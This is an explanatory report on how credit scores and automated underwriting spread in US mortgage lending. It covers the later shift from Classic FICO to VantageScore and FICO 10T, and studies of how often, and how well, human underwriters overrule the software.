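| Year | Fannie Mae's purchases processed by Desktop Underwriter | Freddie Mac's purchases processed by Loan Prospector |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9% | 22% |
| 1998 | 22% | 36% |
| 1999 | 39% | 50% |
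| 2000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% |
| 2002 | 60% | 60% |

Company representatives gave trade journals higher figures, including 54 per cent for Loan Prospector in 1997. Usage rose sharply in 1998, when another wave of refinancing again left lenders short of underwriters. It levelled off at around 60 per cent, partly because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac let some very large lenders use other automated systems. Norwest, for example, agreed to sell only to Freddie Mac in return for permission to use an alternative to Loan Prospector. Small lenders lacked that bargaining power and had to use the system the buyer offered or underwrite by hand.

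Some lenders relied on credit scores more than the buyers of their loans wanted. In 1997 Freddie Mac sent lenders across the country a memorandum urging them not to approve or reject applicants on credit scores alone, according to the Los Angeles Times. Lenders must therefore have had reasons to use scores besides Freddie Mac's instructions. Roger Smith of Compass Bank gave one such reason in American Banker's *Fair, Isaac Sees Wider Use of Credit Scoring*, saying that underwriters could check a file less carefully if the applicant's score was high enough.

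### Separating the software from the rules

Automated underwriting could have changed lending by making the old decisions faster or by making different decisions. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found a way to tell these apart, because the first versions of the two systems differed. Freddie Mac built new statistical rules into Loan Prospector from the start. Fannie Mae's programmers mostly encoded its existing manual guidelines in Desktop Underwriter and adopted similar statistical rules only around 1997. (For this history the study relies on trade journals and on *A Shift in the Mortgage Landscape*, an article that John Straka published in 2000.)

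The rules changed most on debt. Manual guidelines usually limited a borrower's monthly debt payments to 36 per cent of income, with some discretion. According to press reports, Loan Prospector accepted ratios as high as 72 per cent, at first mainly for borrowers with compensating strengths such as a large down payment or substantial savings.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared 27 early adopters, nine of which had started with Loan Prospector and the rest with Desktop Underwriter. Both groups had automated at about the same time, so a difference that emerged between them afterwards should reflect the new rules. If the share of large loans rose by 5 percentage points at the Loan Prospector lenders and by 3 at the others, the estimated effect of the new rules would be 2 percentage points.

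Their data did not include borrowers' debt payments, so they counted loans of more than 2.5 times the borrower's annual income. For someone earning $40,000, that means a loan above $100,000. At the interest rates of the time, housing costs on such a loan would take about 27.5 per cent of income, so a household with fairly heavy other debts would reach the old 36 per cent limit.

The study used 675,032 home-purchase loans from 1992 to 1996 and compared borrowers of similar income in the same ZIP code and year whose loans were sold to the same type of buyer. Loan Prospector raised the share of large loans by 1.94 percentage points from an average of 22 per cent, an increase of roughly a tenth. The average loan grew by about 5 per cent of the borrower's annual income.

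To test whether lenders that chose Loan Prospector had been planning to lend more aggressively anyway, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan predicted each lender's choice from the company it already sold loans to, which was the best predictor. They got a similar result. They also found almost no effect on government-insured loans and loans sold to Fannie Mae, which had to satisfy other rules. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. They estimated about 30 per cent in a draft of March 2024 and 18 per cent in January 2025, before they made the comparisons finer and left out refinancing.

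Automation by itself did much less. Compared with similar lenders that had not joined the pilots, Loan Prospector users cut the time from application to closing by 3.6 days and Desktop Underwriter users by 3.0 days. Refusals came 11 and 6 days sooner, respectively. Gates and colleagues write that processing time for an application fell from days or weeks to minutes. That may be true of the underwriting decision, but borrowers still had to wait for the other steps in buying a house.

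The new rules also gave lenders a reason to adopt Loan Prospector that had little to do with speed. Some loans met Freddie Mac's standards only under the proprietary rules in Loan Prospector, so lenders had to use it to sell those loans to Freddie Mac. A lender that kept to the manual limits also risked losing borrowers to a competitor that could offer them more.

That competition may have become fiercer as the software spread. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that house prices rose by a further 1.8 per cent by 1996 in areas where the first Loan Prospector users had a market share 4.4 points higher. Higher prices mean buyers need larger loans, which makes it more costly for lenders to keep strict limits. Economists disagree about this effect. In *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit*, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019) conclude that rising house prices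 caused the growth in mortgages in the 2000s, not the reverse. They argue that if easier lending had driven prices, the effect should have been strongest in poorer areas, where it was absent. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that lending grew at all income levels and that most lenders adopted the software years after its release. Their evidence on local prices in the mid-1990s is fairly good, but their estimate for the whole country assumes that later adopters had the same effect as the first ones.

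### Freddie Mac's comparison with human underwriters

Freddie Mac claimed that Loan Prospector assessed borrowers with "consistency and accuracy no human underwriter can match", according to American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*. Gates and colleagues, who all worked at Freddie Mac, tested the claim on nearly 1,000 loans that a major lender had made in 1993 and 1994 under an affordable housing programme. Human underwriters had rated each loan "accept" or "caution". The researchers ran the loans through a reconstruction of the 1995 version of Loan Prospector and checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001.

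| Loan Prospector | Human underwriters | Share of loans | Delinquency rate (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |

The underwriters' ratings differed from Loan Prospector's on almost half of the loans, and where they differed, the software's were right far more often. Across all the rows, the loans the underwriters accepted had a delinquency rate 1.03 times the average, and the loans they marked "caution" had a rate 0.96 times the average, so their ratings were no better than sorting the files at random. The loans that Loan Prospector marked "caution" became delinquent nearly eight times as often as the ones it accepted.

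This result may not hold for all underwriters. Every loan in the sample had already been approved, so the underwriters' most obvious refusals were missing. The loans came from one programme at one lender, for borrowers whose files may have been unusually hard to judge. And the company that sold the software ran the test. Similarly, Inside Mortgage Finance, a trade publication, noted that the Freddie Mac Foundation had sponsored a report favouring Loan Prospector over manual underwriting for minority borrowers. Still, the eight-to-one gap is too large to dismiss as salesmanship. Later experiments, with more data and independent authors, are better evidence on when human judgement helps.

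Gates and colleagues also report that later versions of Loan Prospector accepted a larger share of applicants. When they put the applications of 2002 through three successive versions, the share of low- and moderate-income households accepted rose from about 52 per cent with the 1995 version to 83 per cent with the 2002 version. They credit better prediction, but Freddie Mac had also become willing to take more risk. In the sample of nearly 1,000 loans, the 1995 version accepted 45 per cent, with a delinquency rate of 0.21 times the average. The 2000 version accepted 87 per cent, with a rate of about 0.70 times the average. Freddie Mac's managers still decided how many people to accept, and they could now change that for every lender that used the software by issuing a new version.

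### Beyond the two buyers

Lenders soon used scores in ways that neither Fannie Mae nor Freddie Mac controlled. Ken Palla of Fair, Isaac told American Banker in the late 1990s that lenders used them "across the entire life of a loan", and that some were considering using them to set interest rates. With each new use, a lender had another process to rebuild if it stopped using scores.

*From new deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) connects commercial credit scores to the rise of subprime mortgage finance, the lending to riskier borrowers that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. During the housing boom, investment banks and private investors temporarily overtook Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These investors accepted risks that the two companies traditionally had not, and they could have chosen another measure of borrower quality. They kept the FICO score, which was already familiar to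 lenders, rating agencies and others who had to price pools of loans they had never seen.

### A better tool, a powerful buyer or a self-reinforcing standard

The merits of credit scoring best explain its early adoption. Card issuers and car lenders adopted it without pressure from a dominant buyer, and Countrywide automated its underwriting to save labour before Freddie Mac offered any such system. Freddie Mac's comparison, though flawed, suggests that mortgage lenders gained accuracy too. But those results came years after 1995, so they cannot have persuaded lenders at the time. By 1995 the general score had been on sale for six years, and mortgage lenders had mostly made little use of it.

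The timing suggests that loan buyers drove the adoption of credit scores in mortgage lending. Lenders adopted scores soon after Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy mortgages, asked for them. They chose software according to which of the two companies they sold to, and there is little sign that they compared the systems on merit. The FHFA, the federal agency that now regulates both companies, observes that their underwriting practices determine the terms of many ordinary mortgages. But two years after the software's release, most lenders still weren't putting most of their loans through it, which is slower than one would expect if they had been forced to use it. Many lenders that used it also ran it on loans they had no plans to sell to either company.

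Self-reinforcing adoption accounts well for Fannie Mae's fear of becoming a dumping ground and for private investors' use of a scale everyone already knew. But nobody has measured how much one lender's use of credit scores increased the benefit to the next. The jump in software use in 1998 is weak evidence of this effect, because the refinancing boom gave every lender a reason to automate at once, whatever its competitors were doing.

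For decades, mortgage lenders could stay in business without scoring applicants, so competition alone had not been enough to make them adopt scoring. The timing of the change was probably determined by two companies that bought a large share of all mortgages, when they changed which loans they wanted to buy. Lenders found it easy to keep using scores because scores were useful.

Freddie Mac's automated system, Loan Prospector, returned "accept" or "caution" for most applications. Freddie Mac did not ask lenders to get rid of their underwriters, and it would still buy a "caution" loan if an underwriter assessed it by hand and found that it qualified. Supporters of scoring expected this to improve human judgement, since underwriters would spend less time on easy files and more on hard ones. Lenders also needed fewer underwriters each time Freddie Mac released a version of Loan Prospector that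 accepted more people.

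## What it takes to replace a credit score

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac took two or three years to make the FICO score standard in mortgage lending, but replacing the version they chose, now known as Classic FICO, has taken far longer. The two companies and their regulator, the FHFA, began working to replace it in 2014, according to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026), and they now plan to retire it in September 2028. Because they published their plans and revised them in public, the case is an unusually good record of switching costs.

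Two newer scores, VantageScore 4.0 (the credit bureaus' rival to FICO) and Fair Isaac's own FICO 10T, will replace it. Both count any recorded rent payments and use "trended" data, which track a borrower's debts over time. Suppose two people each owe $4,000 on their credit cards, but a year ago one owed $9,000 and the other $500. Classic FICO treats them the same because it relies on a snapshot, whereas the newer models can distinguish the borrower who is paying off debt from the one who is running it up.

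### Ten years from statute to retirement

The Credit Score Competition Act of 2018 required the FHFA to set up a process for validating credit scores for the two companies. In October 2022 the agency approved both new models. It expected a "multiyear effort", after which lenders would have to supply both new scores with every loan (FHFA 2022). To offset some of the cost, the agency would require credit reports from two bureaus instead of three.

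A timetable followed in October 2023, and Inman's *Rollout of new mortgage credit scoring models pushed back* (2025) gives its main dates.

| Step | Timetable of October 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accept two credit reports instead of three | Early 2024 | Still undecided in late October 2026 |
| Publish past VantageScore 4.0 scores | Early 2025 | July 2024 |
| Publish past FICO 10T scores | Early 2025 | July 2026 |
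| Require both new scores and retire Classic FICO | Late 2025 | Retirement due in September 2028; lenders will choose one of the new scores |

In January 2025 the two companies replaced the late-2025 deadline with a date "to be determined". Freddie Mac's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* attributes the change to industry feedback. Lenders were also still waiting for the FICO 10T data, and the FHFA and both companies declined to tell Inman whether that had caused the delay. Fair Isaac said it had been working on the release for a year, but it agreed terms only in December 2025. Whatever the reason for the delay, the plan required both new scores for every loan, so VantageScore could not start without FICO 10T. That gave Fair Isaac some control over when its own protected position would end.

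The FHFA removed this dependency in July 2025, when its new director, Bill Pulte, announced that lenders could use either VantageScore 4.0 or Classic FICO. Lenders then waited more than nine months before Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac opened a limited rollout in April 2026. It began with 21 lenders, according to MBA NewsLink's *Breaking Advocacy Update*, and had grown to 50 by early September. Pulte then told the two companies to accept VantageScore from all lenders, and Fannie Mae sent lenders a formal letter on 9 September.

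FICO 10T will go through the same stages. The FHFA's timetable of 24 November 2026 schedules pilot loans for December 2027, a limited rollout for April 2028 and general use for that September. These dates are only targets (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for the government, will accept both new scores from January 2027. Baynes (2026) reports in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* that the Mortgage Bankers Association and a brokers' group both hope for a faster schedule.

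### Everything that used the old score

The FICO score was hard to replace largely because investors, insurers and lenders all used it to describe the same loan to one another. Fannie Mae's own underwriting software was not the main obstacle. According to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*, the software "does not use credit scores to assess credit risk". It has its own risk model, which already considered trended data and rent. Borrowers also needed a minimum score before the model would assess their loans, until Fannie Mae dropped that requirement in November 2025.

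Investors who buy mortgage-backed securities, or who agree to bear some mortgage losses, needed to learn what a VantageScore of 700 meant. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac therefore published the scores that borrowers on loans going back to 2013 would have had under each new model. Investors could compare those scores with what happened to the loans. Fannie Mae also had to change the files it gives investors, starting in October 2026.

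Prices had to change too. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge upfront fees, called loan-level price adjustments, that depend partly on the credit score. VantageScore now uses the same scale as FICO, but the rating agency KBRA (2025) found that VantageScore 4.0 systematically gives borrowers higher numbers. A lender that looked up a VantageScore in the FICO fee table would often pay less for the same borrower. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac therefore priced the scores separately at first, requiring lenders to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, one of the largest lenders, described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Under that rule, the lender would have priced such a borrower at 688. Since 1 October 2026, it can use the full 708 (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift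 to VantageScore*). If the higher score cuts the fee by half a percentage point, the lender saves $1,500 on a $300,000 loan.

The proposal to use fewer credit reports would have changed the scores lenders use again. Lenders obtain a score from each of the three bureaus and take the middle one. (If several people are borrowing together, lenders use the lowest of their middle scores for the loan.) For a borrower with scores of 700, 715 and 740, the middle score is 715. With only two reports, the existing rule takes the lower score, which would be 700 or 715 depending on which bureau the lender left out. The FHFA kept the three reports for the time being to limit the cost and complexity of the change.

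Private mortgage insurers, which cover part of the loss on many loans with small down payments, needed new rules and data standards. Software vendors had to update the programs lenders use to prepare loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had published a new data format in 2023 that could carry several scores for one loan, but left that feature out of the first rollout. Lenders instead put the VantageScore where the FICO score used to go and add a code to identify it. The switch became manageable partly because the two companies reduced its scope, with one score per loan, the same three reports and nearly the same data file.

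### Why no lender could go first

Before the rollout, a lender that sold loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had to supply Classic FICO scores. It could also buy a VantageScore, but it still had to pay for the FICO scores. This requirement, which was compulsion rather than lock-in, applied to lenders outside the limited rollout until September 2026.

Private securitisations offer a better test of lock-in, because the two companies' rules don't apply there. Lenders have put loans with new scores into these pools, but they typically supplied Classic FICO scores as well (Sinnock, 2026, *S&P prepping for new scores' move to private-label RMBS*). Investors wanted to see how loans with the new scores performed. In June 2026 the rating agency Fitch was prepared to rate pools in which alternative scores accounted for 10 per cent or less (Nunes, 2026, *As new credit score models hit RMBS, investors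 want performance data*). A lender that dropped FICO before others did would therefore have had trouble getting its loans into a pool. If more lenders used the new scores, investors would get the performance data they were waiting for, and other lenders could switch more easily.

Lenders that keep their loans have no investor to satisfy and could change scores whenever they liked, so this network effect does not explain their caution. Melissa Cohn, a regional vice president at the mortgage firm William Raveis, told Once (2026, *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules*) that she hadn't seen any such lender "stepping up to the plate". They may doubt that VantageScore is better, expect too small a gain to justify the work, or be used to FICO.

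Cohn said her own firm would also stay with FICO, which she considered more conservative, until it was "forced to use" VantageScore. She worried that VantageScore can score people with only a month of credit history, and that lenders would face extra expense if Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration came to prefer different scores. Hollier had predicted in May that lenders and investors would stay cautious until the fee tables were clearer (*Questions Remain on VantageScore 4.0 Implementation*, 2026). According to Andres, lenders also had to work out how each score would affect who qualified, how many applications turned into loans and what price those loans would fetch (*FHFA Opens VantageScore To All GSE Lenders, Eyes Credit Report Overhaul*, 2026). Some of these reasons concern other companies' choices, but a lender with no competitors would still have to test a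 new score before relying on it.

### How many loans use VantageScore

Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* reports that 37 per cent of conventional applications created in Desktop Underwriter in September 2026 included a VantageScore 4.0. (Conventional mortgages have no government insurance or guarantee.) VantageScore Solutions, which the three bureaus own, reports a much lower share for finished loans. It says lenders had used the score for more than 9 per cent of the mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac securitised between 1 May and 31 August (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*).

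These figures can both be right. Fannie Mae counted applications in the month when every lender gained access, and VantageScore Solutions counted completed loans from four months when at most 50 lenders could take part. An application takes time to become a loan, and many never do. An application with a VantageScore may also include a FICO score, which the lender may use when it sells the loan. Pennymac, a large lender, requires both scores on VantageScore loans that it buys from other lenders. Suppose 370 of 1,000 applications include a VantageScore and lenders choose FICO for 170 of those. If every application is equally likely to become a loan, 20 per cent of the loans will count as VantageScore loans.

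*VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives the latest company figures, which put VantageScore's share above 20 per cent in October, up from 5 per cent in September. The dollar volume of VantageScore loans rose by 171 per cent, but total mortgage volume fell by 29 per cent. If the total had not fallen, the share would have reached only about 14 per cent. September's share was also lower than the average for the previous four months, which is odd because fewer lenders had access then. The company may have calculated the figures differently, or a few large lenders may move the monthly total. *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that on 14 August, United Wholesale Mortgage and Rocket Mortgage each used VantageScore for more than 30 per cent of the loans they sent to the two buyers, while others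 lagged.

The October increase also coincided with the single fee table. Lenders can choose a score separately for each loan, so they have a reason to use whichever number is higher. Suppose one borrower has a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. A second has a long credit record, which can lower a VantageScore relative to FICO, and scores 760 on FICO and 744 on VantageScore. Their average is 701 on FICO and 726 on VantageScore, but a lender that picks the higher score for each can report an average of 734. The borrowers are no more likely to repay, yet Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may collect less for bearing the risk. The companies have promised measures to limit such risks. Until there is evidence on how these loans perform, the rise in VantageScore's share shows that lenders can switch quickly when switching is profitable, but it is much weaker evidence about which model predicts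 better.

Rocket Mortgage reported an average saving of $1,600 at closing, but that average includes only borrowers who saved money.

### A choice of supplier

The two buyers and their regulator reopened the market for credit scores, but it took an act of Congress, eight years and changes at companies throughout the mortgage business before every lender could choose a rival score. The threat of competition has already had some effect on Fair Isaac. Pulte accused it of raising the price of a score by 1,800 per cent since 2020, and its shares fell by about 20 per cent when he opened the market. In October the company said it would hold its wholesale price at $10 for lenders and brokers in one of its programmes.

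However, the new competitor, VantageScore, belongs to the three big credit bureaus. Lenders can now avoid paying for a FICO score, but with either score they must still buy credit reports from all three bureaus, which Pulte also accused of overcharging.

The FHFA did not propose lending without scores, and neither did the two companies or the trade groups that responded to the change. The Mortgage Bankers Association asked the FHFA to require only one score for borrowers at 700 or above, which would cut the cost of scoring those borrowers but still leave each of them with a score. Fannie Mae went further by dropping its minimum FICO score, but it replaced the minimum with its own statistical model. Borrowers with no credit score could already get a loan, since the two companies required scores only "when available".

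Lenders may want to keep scoring because it works, so this silence does not prove that they are locked into it. Nobody tested what a lender would lose by giving it up. Scores also remain part of the process when a person makes the decision, though the supplier may change. Fannie Mae now lets lenders use VantageScore for loans that they underwrite by hand.

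## How often lenders overrule automated underwriting

A lender that sees no practical way to do without scoring can still overrule the software on individual applications. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Bhutta and colleagues, Federal Reserve economists who were studying racial discrimination. They compared lenders' decisions with the recommendations of underwriting software, which is not allowed to consider race.

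A study published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025 started with 14.9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 to buy or refinance a home. It kept only applications for ordinary 30-year fixed-rate loans that had complete records and where the lender had used one of three systems: Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor (formerly Loan Prospector) or TOTAL, the Federal Housing Administration's scorecard. That left 8,975,213 applications. Lenders denied 10 per cent of them, the software gave 6 per cent an unfavourable recommendation, and the lender's decision differed from the software's recommendation in 9 per cent.

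### Two directions of override

The two denial rates are only 4 points apart because disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out. The size of each can be derived from the published figures. Let a be the percentage of all applications that the software passed and the lender denied, and b the percentage that the software marked down and the lender approved. Applications that both turned down count towards both denial rates, so they drop out of the difference between them. Then

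a + b = 9

a − b = 10 − 6 = 4

which gives a = 6.5 and b = 2.5. The software passed 94 per cent of applications, so lenders reversed 6.5/94, or about 7 per cent, of its favourable recommendations. They reversed 2.5/6, or about 42 per cent, of the unfavourable ones.

The second result is sensitive to rounding because the published figures are whole percentages and the divisor is small. If each of the three figures is off by up to half a point, the true rate could be anywhere from 32 to 50 per cent, rather than 42. An appendix to the study splits the applications by recommendation, which gives both rates directly.

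| Software's recommendation | Applications | Lender approved | Lender denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 8,372,025 | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| Unfavourable | 572,131 | 39.6% | 60.4% |

Lenders turned down roughly 578,000 applicants the software had passed and approved roughly 227,000 it had not passed. In about seven in ten of these disagreements, the lender was stricter than the software's recommendation.

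### Disagreements that involved no judgement

Not all of the 800,000 disagreements between lenders and the software are cases of an underwriter overruling it. Bhutta and colleagues write the software's recommendation as g(X, u) and the lender's decision as h(X*, u, w, r) + e. X is the information in the federal data, such as the credit score, and u is information that the software uses but the researchers could not see, such as cash reserves. X* is the same information as X after the lender has checked it. The lender may also consider facts that the software leaves out (w) or, illegally, the applicant's race (r). The last term, e, is human error.

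A lender and its software can reach different decisions simply because they used different figures. Suppose Ben reports an income of $90,000 and the software passes his application, but his tax returns then show $70,000. The lender refuses him, though the software might have done the same with the correct income. A low appraisal has a similar effect, because it shows that the house is worth less than the value the lender first entered.

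The functions g and h can also differ because lenders apply overlays, which are their own stricter rules. Bhutta and colleagues looked for overlays by comparing how often different lenders denied White applicants with similar finances and the same software recommendation. The strictest third of lenders denied these applicants about 13 percentage points more often than the most lenient third. The strict lenders' applicants did not seem to be riskier in ways the federal data missed, because the software gave them unfavourable recommendations no more often than it did similar applicants elsewhere. Lenders that were strict with White applicants were also strict with Black applicants. This consistency suggests company policy more than the judgement of individual underwriters, though a department of cautious underwriters would produce much the same pattern.

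The stricter policies probably screened out some real risk. Among 48 lenders whose government-backed loans the researchers could follow, the stricter ones had fewer borrowers who fell 60 days behind within a year, even after adjusting for credit scores, debts and down payments.

Approvals against the recommendation also need careful interpretation. The study counts every result other than "accept/eligible" as unfavourable, including cases where the risk is acceptable but the loan does not fit the programme. A lender that makes and keeps such a loan has not disputed the software's assessment of risk.

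In *Mortgage Scoring and the Myth of Overrides*, an article for the Boston Fed, Wichita State University economist Stanley Longhofer argued that "override" is the wrong word in mortgage lending because the software in effect sorts applications into Yes, No and Maybe, and leaves the large Maybe group for people to decide. An underwriter who approves a Maybe is not overriding the software, because it had not made a decision. A credit card issuer that lends to someone below its cutoff, by contrast, is overriding its scorecard.

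Longhofer is right about the design, and the 39.6 per cent partly measures how often underwriters approve cases that the system refers to them. But a lender that approves a referred case by hand and sells the loan to Fannie Mae gives up the protection that comes with a favourable automated result, so the underwriter has a reason to refuse that is unrelated to the borrower.

The figures also leave out some uses of human judgement. The study's main sample excludes applications that never get a recommendation, and lenders turn down a large share of these. A count of approvals and denials also omits changes to the terms of a loan. ABA Risk and Compliance's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023) counts it as an override when a lender sets an interest rate or fee that differs from its algorithm's result.

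### How many applications go through the software

An override rate covers only applications that received an automated recommendation, as most did in 2018 and 2019. The table shows the shares that received one among applications for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, including "jumbo" loans, which are too large for the government-backed programmes.

| Type of loan | One of the three main systems | Another system | None recorded |
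|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, within the size limits | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| Federal Housing Administration | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| Veterans Administration | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Jumbo | 29% | 29% | 42% |
| All | 88% | 4% | 7% |

Lenders also used automated underwriting for 77 per cent of the loans that they kept on their own books until at least the end of the year. This figure leaves out loans made in the last three months of each year, which lenders might not yet have had time to sell. No buyer's rules required lenders to use automated underwriting for the loans they kept, so they may have found the recommendation useful in itself. They may also have wanted to be able to sell the loans later. The jumbo figures give some support to the second explanation, because lenders used the three main systems much less for loans that they could never sell through the programmes those systems serve.

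### Tolerances for overrides

Banks that use scorecards commonly monitor their override rates, partly because their supervisors do. In 1997 the OCC told national banks to track how overridden loans perform. The FDIC tells its examiners to review the number and types of overrides, check that managers read the override reports, and assess whether overrides have affected the quality of the bank's loans. It sets no numerical limit and accepts that a bank may temporarily need more overrides, for instance until its staff gain confidence in a new system.

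Bankers had no official figure for override rates, so they passed around an unofficial one. In 1999 a reader asked a trade newsletter whether examiners would look for discrimination at any lender that overrode more than 10 per cent of its scores. Compliance Action's *Question & Answer* (1999) replied that this was "more or less right". Examiners, at least at the OCC, were said to use the figure, though it did not appear in their written procedures. The newsletter advised banks to start an audit when the override rate reached 5 per cent or even less, and to look for any loan officer "who believes that he or she knows better than the system".

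The newsletter gave no denominator for the 10 per cent figure. The bank in the OCC's sample tracking table would fail the 10 per cent test if it measured its low-side overrides against applicants below the cutoff, but would pass the 5 per cent test if it measured them against all applicants.

The fear of discrimination behind these tolerances has some basis in the mortgage data. Among applicants with a favourable recommendation, lenders denied Black applicants 5 percentage points more often than White applicants. The gap shrank to 1.8 points when Bhutta and colleagues compared people with similar finances at the same lender. Among applicants with an unfavourable recommendation, the comparable gap was 3 points. The researchers think risk factors missing from their data explain at least part of the remaining gaps. Even so, overrides in both directions left Black applicants worse off than similar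 White applicants.

Compliance Action also suggested that if a bank's bad debts include a disproportionate number of loans that the scorecard would have refused, the bank has evidence that the system works "(and the loan officer doesn't)". This test is unfair to a good officer. Suppose 2 per cent of a bank's loans go bad, but 8 per cent of applicants just below the cutoff would default if the bank lent to all of them. If an officer approves some of these applicants and only 5 per cent of those approved default, the officer has picked safer borrowers than the score alone could, even though their loans fail two and a half times as often as the bank's average loan. To judge the overrides, the bank should compare them with loans just above the cutoff, which it was willing to make anyway.

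A limit on overrides also distorts the reported override rate. For example, a bank might allow overrides on 5 per cent of applications when its underwriters would otherwise overrule 8 per cent. They would override the clearest cases and accept the model's other recommendations, and the bank would report 5 per cent. If the model deteriorated over the next year, so that the underwriters would otherwise overrule 15 per cent, the bank would still report 5 per cent. Its managers would learn more from a list of the recommendations that the underwriters disagreed with but left in place.

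### Change over time

Data from 2018 and 2019 alone cannot show whether human override is eroding. No one appears to have published a national series of override rates. The closest available data is a quarterly FHFA series on the percentage of applications that Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems accept. The agency warns that these are not lenders' final decisions. The series also uses only the last submission of each application, so if an underwriter corrects an error and turns a referral into an acceptance, only the acceptance counts.

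Researchers could use the federal mortgage data to track how often lenders overrule automated underwriting each year. Inside Mortgage Finance already publishes year-over-year tables of automated underwriting and lenders' actions. But the data could support such tracking only from 2018, more than twenty years after Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector and too late to show what happened as lenders came to rely on the software.

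Evidence from the earlier period is fragmentary. *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review*, by Collins, Harvey and Nigro, examines 2,266 home improvement loan applications that one large regional lender received in 1996. The lender used two scores as well as human review, and denied 41.7 per cent of applicants. Collins and colleagues calculated whom it would have denied using only the credit bureau score, with a cutoff that produced the same overall denial rate. It would have denied about 52 fewer applicants with low or moderate incomes and about 51 more with higher incomes, so at least 4.5 per cent of the decisions would have been different. That figure can't be combined with the 9 per cent for 2019 to show a trend, because the loans were of a different kind and the researchers chose the cutoff.

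Even a long series would be hard to interpret, because the software changes too. Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, describes a July 2017 update to Desktop Underwriter. Until then, Fannie Mae withheld favourable recommendations from many applicants with heavy debts, because lenders' data on income and debts had become unreliable before the financial crisis. Only about half of applicants whose debt payments exceeded 45 per cent of income got a favourable recommendation, roughly half the rate for everyone else. After the update removed these restrictions, the two groups' rates became similar.

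Suppose an underwriter would approve 70 of 100 such applicants on their merits. The old software approves only 50 of those 70, so the underwriter overrules it 20 times. The new software approves all 70 and nobody else. The override rate drops from 20 per cent to zero, although the underwriter is as independent as before and makes the same decisions.

### Three lenders with the same override rate

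A low override rate can mean that the model is accurate, that the cases are easy, or that reviewers are reluctant to overrule the model. In a hypothetical example, three lenders each receive 1,000 applications. Their software makes mistakes only on borderline cases, and every override corrects a mistake.

| | Borderline cases | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Override rate | Mistakes left standing |
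|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender with a good model | 500 | 20 | 20 | 2% | 0 |
| Lender with easy cases | 100 | 20 | 20 | 2% | 0 |
| Lender with a timid reviewer | 500 | 100 | 20 | 2% | 80 |

The first two reviewers correct every mistake, while the third lets four out of five stand, perhaps out of fear of blame or from automation bias, the tendency to accept a recommendation without enough checking. Someone who saw only the override rates could not tell the three apart. The lender with easy cases is also at more risk than it appears, because its software is wrong about one borderline case in five, the same rate as at the third reviewer's lender. If a recession pushed its borderline cases up to 500, its reviewer would face 100 mistakes instead of 20.

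Real mortgage lenders resemble the lender with easy cases in that many difficult cases never reach their underwriting software. Bhutta and colleagues compared the number of people whose credit a mortgage lender had checked with the number who went on to apply. People with low credit scores were much less likely to apply, probably in part because loan officers discouraged them.

A high rate is just as ambiguous. If the third reviewer had overruled the software 100 times, the rate would have been 10 per cent, even if the reviewer had picked those files at random and made most of the decisions worse.

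How lenders respond when the software's recommendations change may be a better indication of how much they depend on it. Rahman studied the 2017 update to Desktop Underwriter by comparing counties where lenders relied on it to different degrees. The update would have raised the mortgage approval rate by about 5 percentage points in a county where lenders used no other automated system. The effect was smaller in counties with more loan officers per applicant, and larger where more of the market belonged to lenders whose customers could complete an application without dealing with a person. Rahman suggests that loan officers gather information the software lacks, so its recommendation matters less to the final decision.

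This is some evidence that lenders with more people involved follow the software less closely, but it does not show that the others had stopped using their own judgement. A favourable recommendation also signals that Fannie Mae will buy the loan, so the update gave lenders a financial reason to approve people they might already have considered creditworthy. The effect was stronger where non-bank lenders, which have no deposits and need to sell their loans, had a larger market share. The lenders that followed the new recommendations did not obviously make a mistake either, since two years later borrowers with heavy debts were no more likely to be behind on their payments, relative to other borrowers, than they had been before the update.

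## Whether human overrides improve decisions

Lenders that closely followed Fannie Mae's 2017 update did no obvious harm. Losing underwriters' overrides would even be an improvement if those overrides mostly made decisions worse. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, partly because lenders never see the results of many overrides.

### Loans that were never made

A lender learns whether an applicant would have repaid only if it makes the loan. If an underwriter approves Ben against the system's recommendation, his payments will eventually show whether that was wise, but if the underwriter refuses Ana, there will be no payments to judge by. Most of the disagreements that Bhutta and colleagues counted were refusals, so they left no repayment record.

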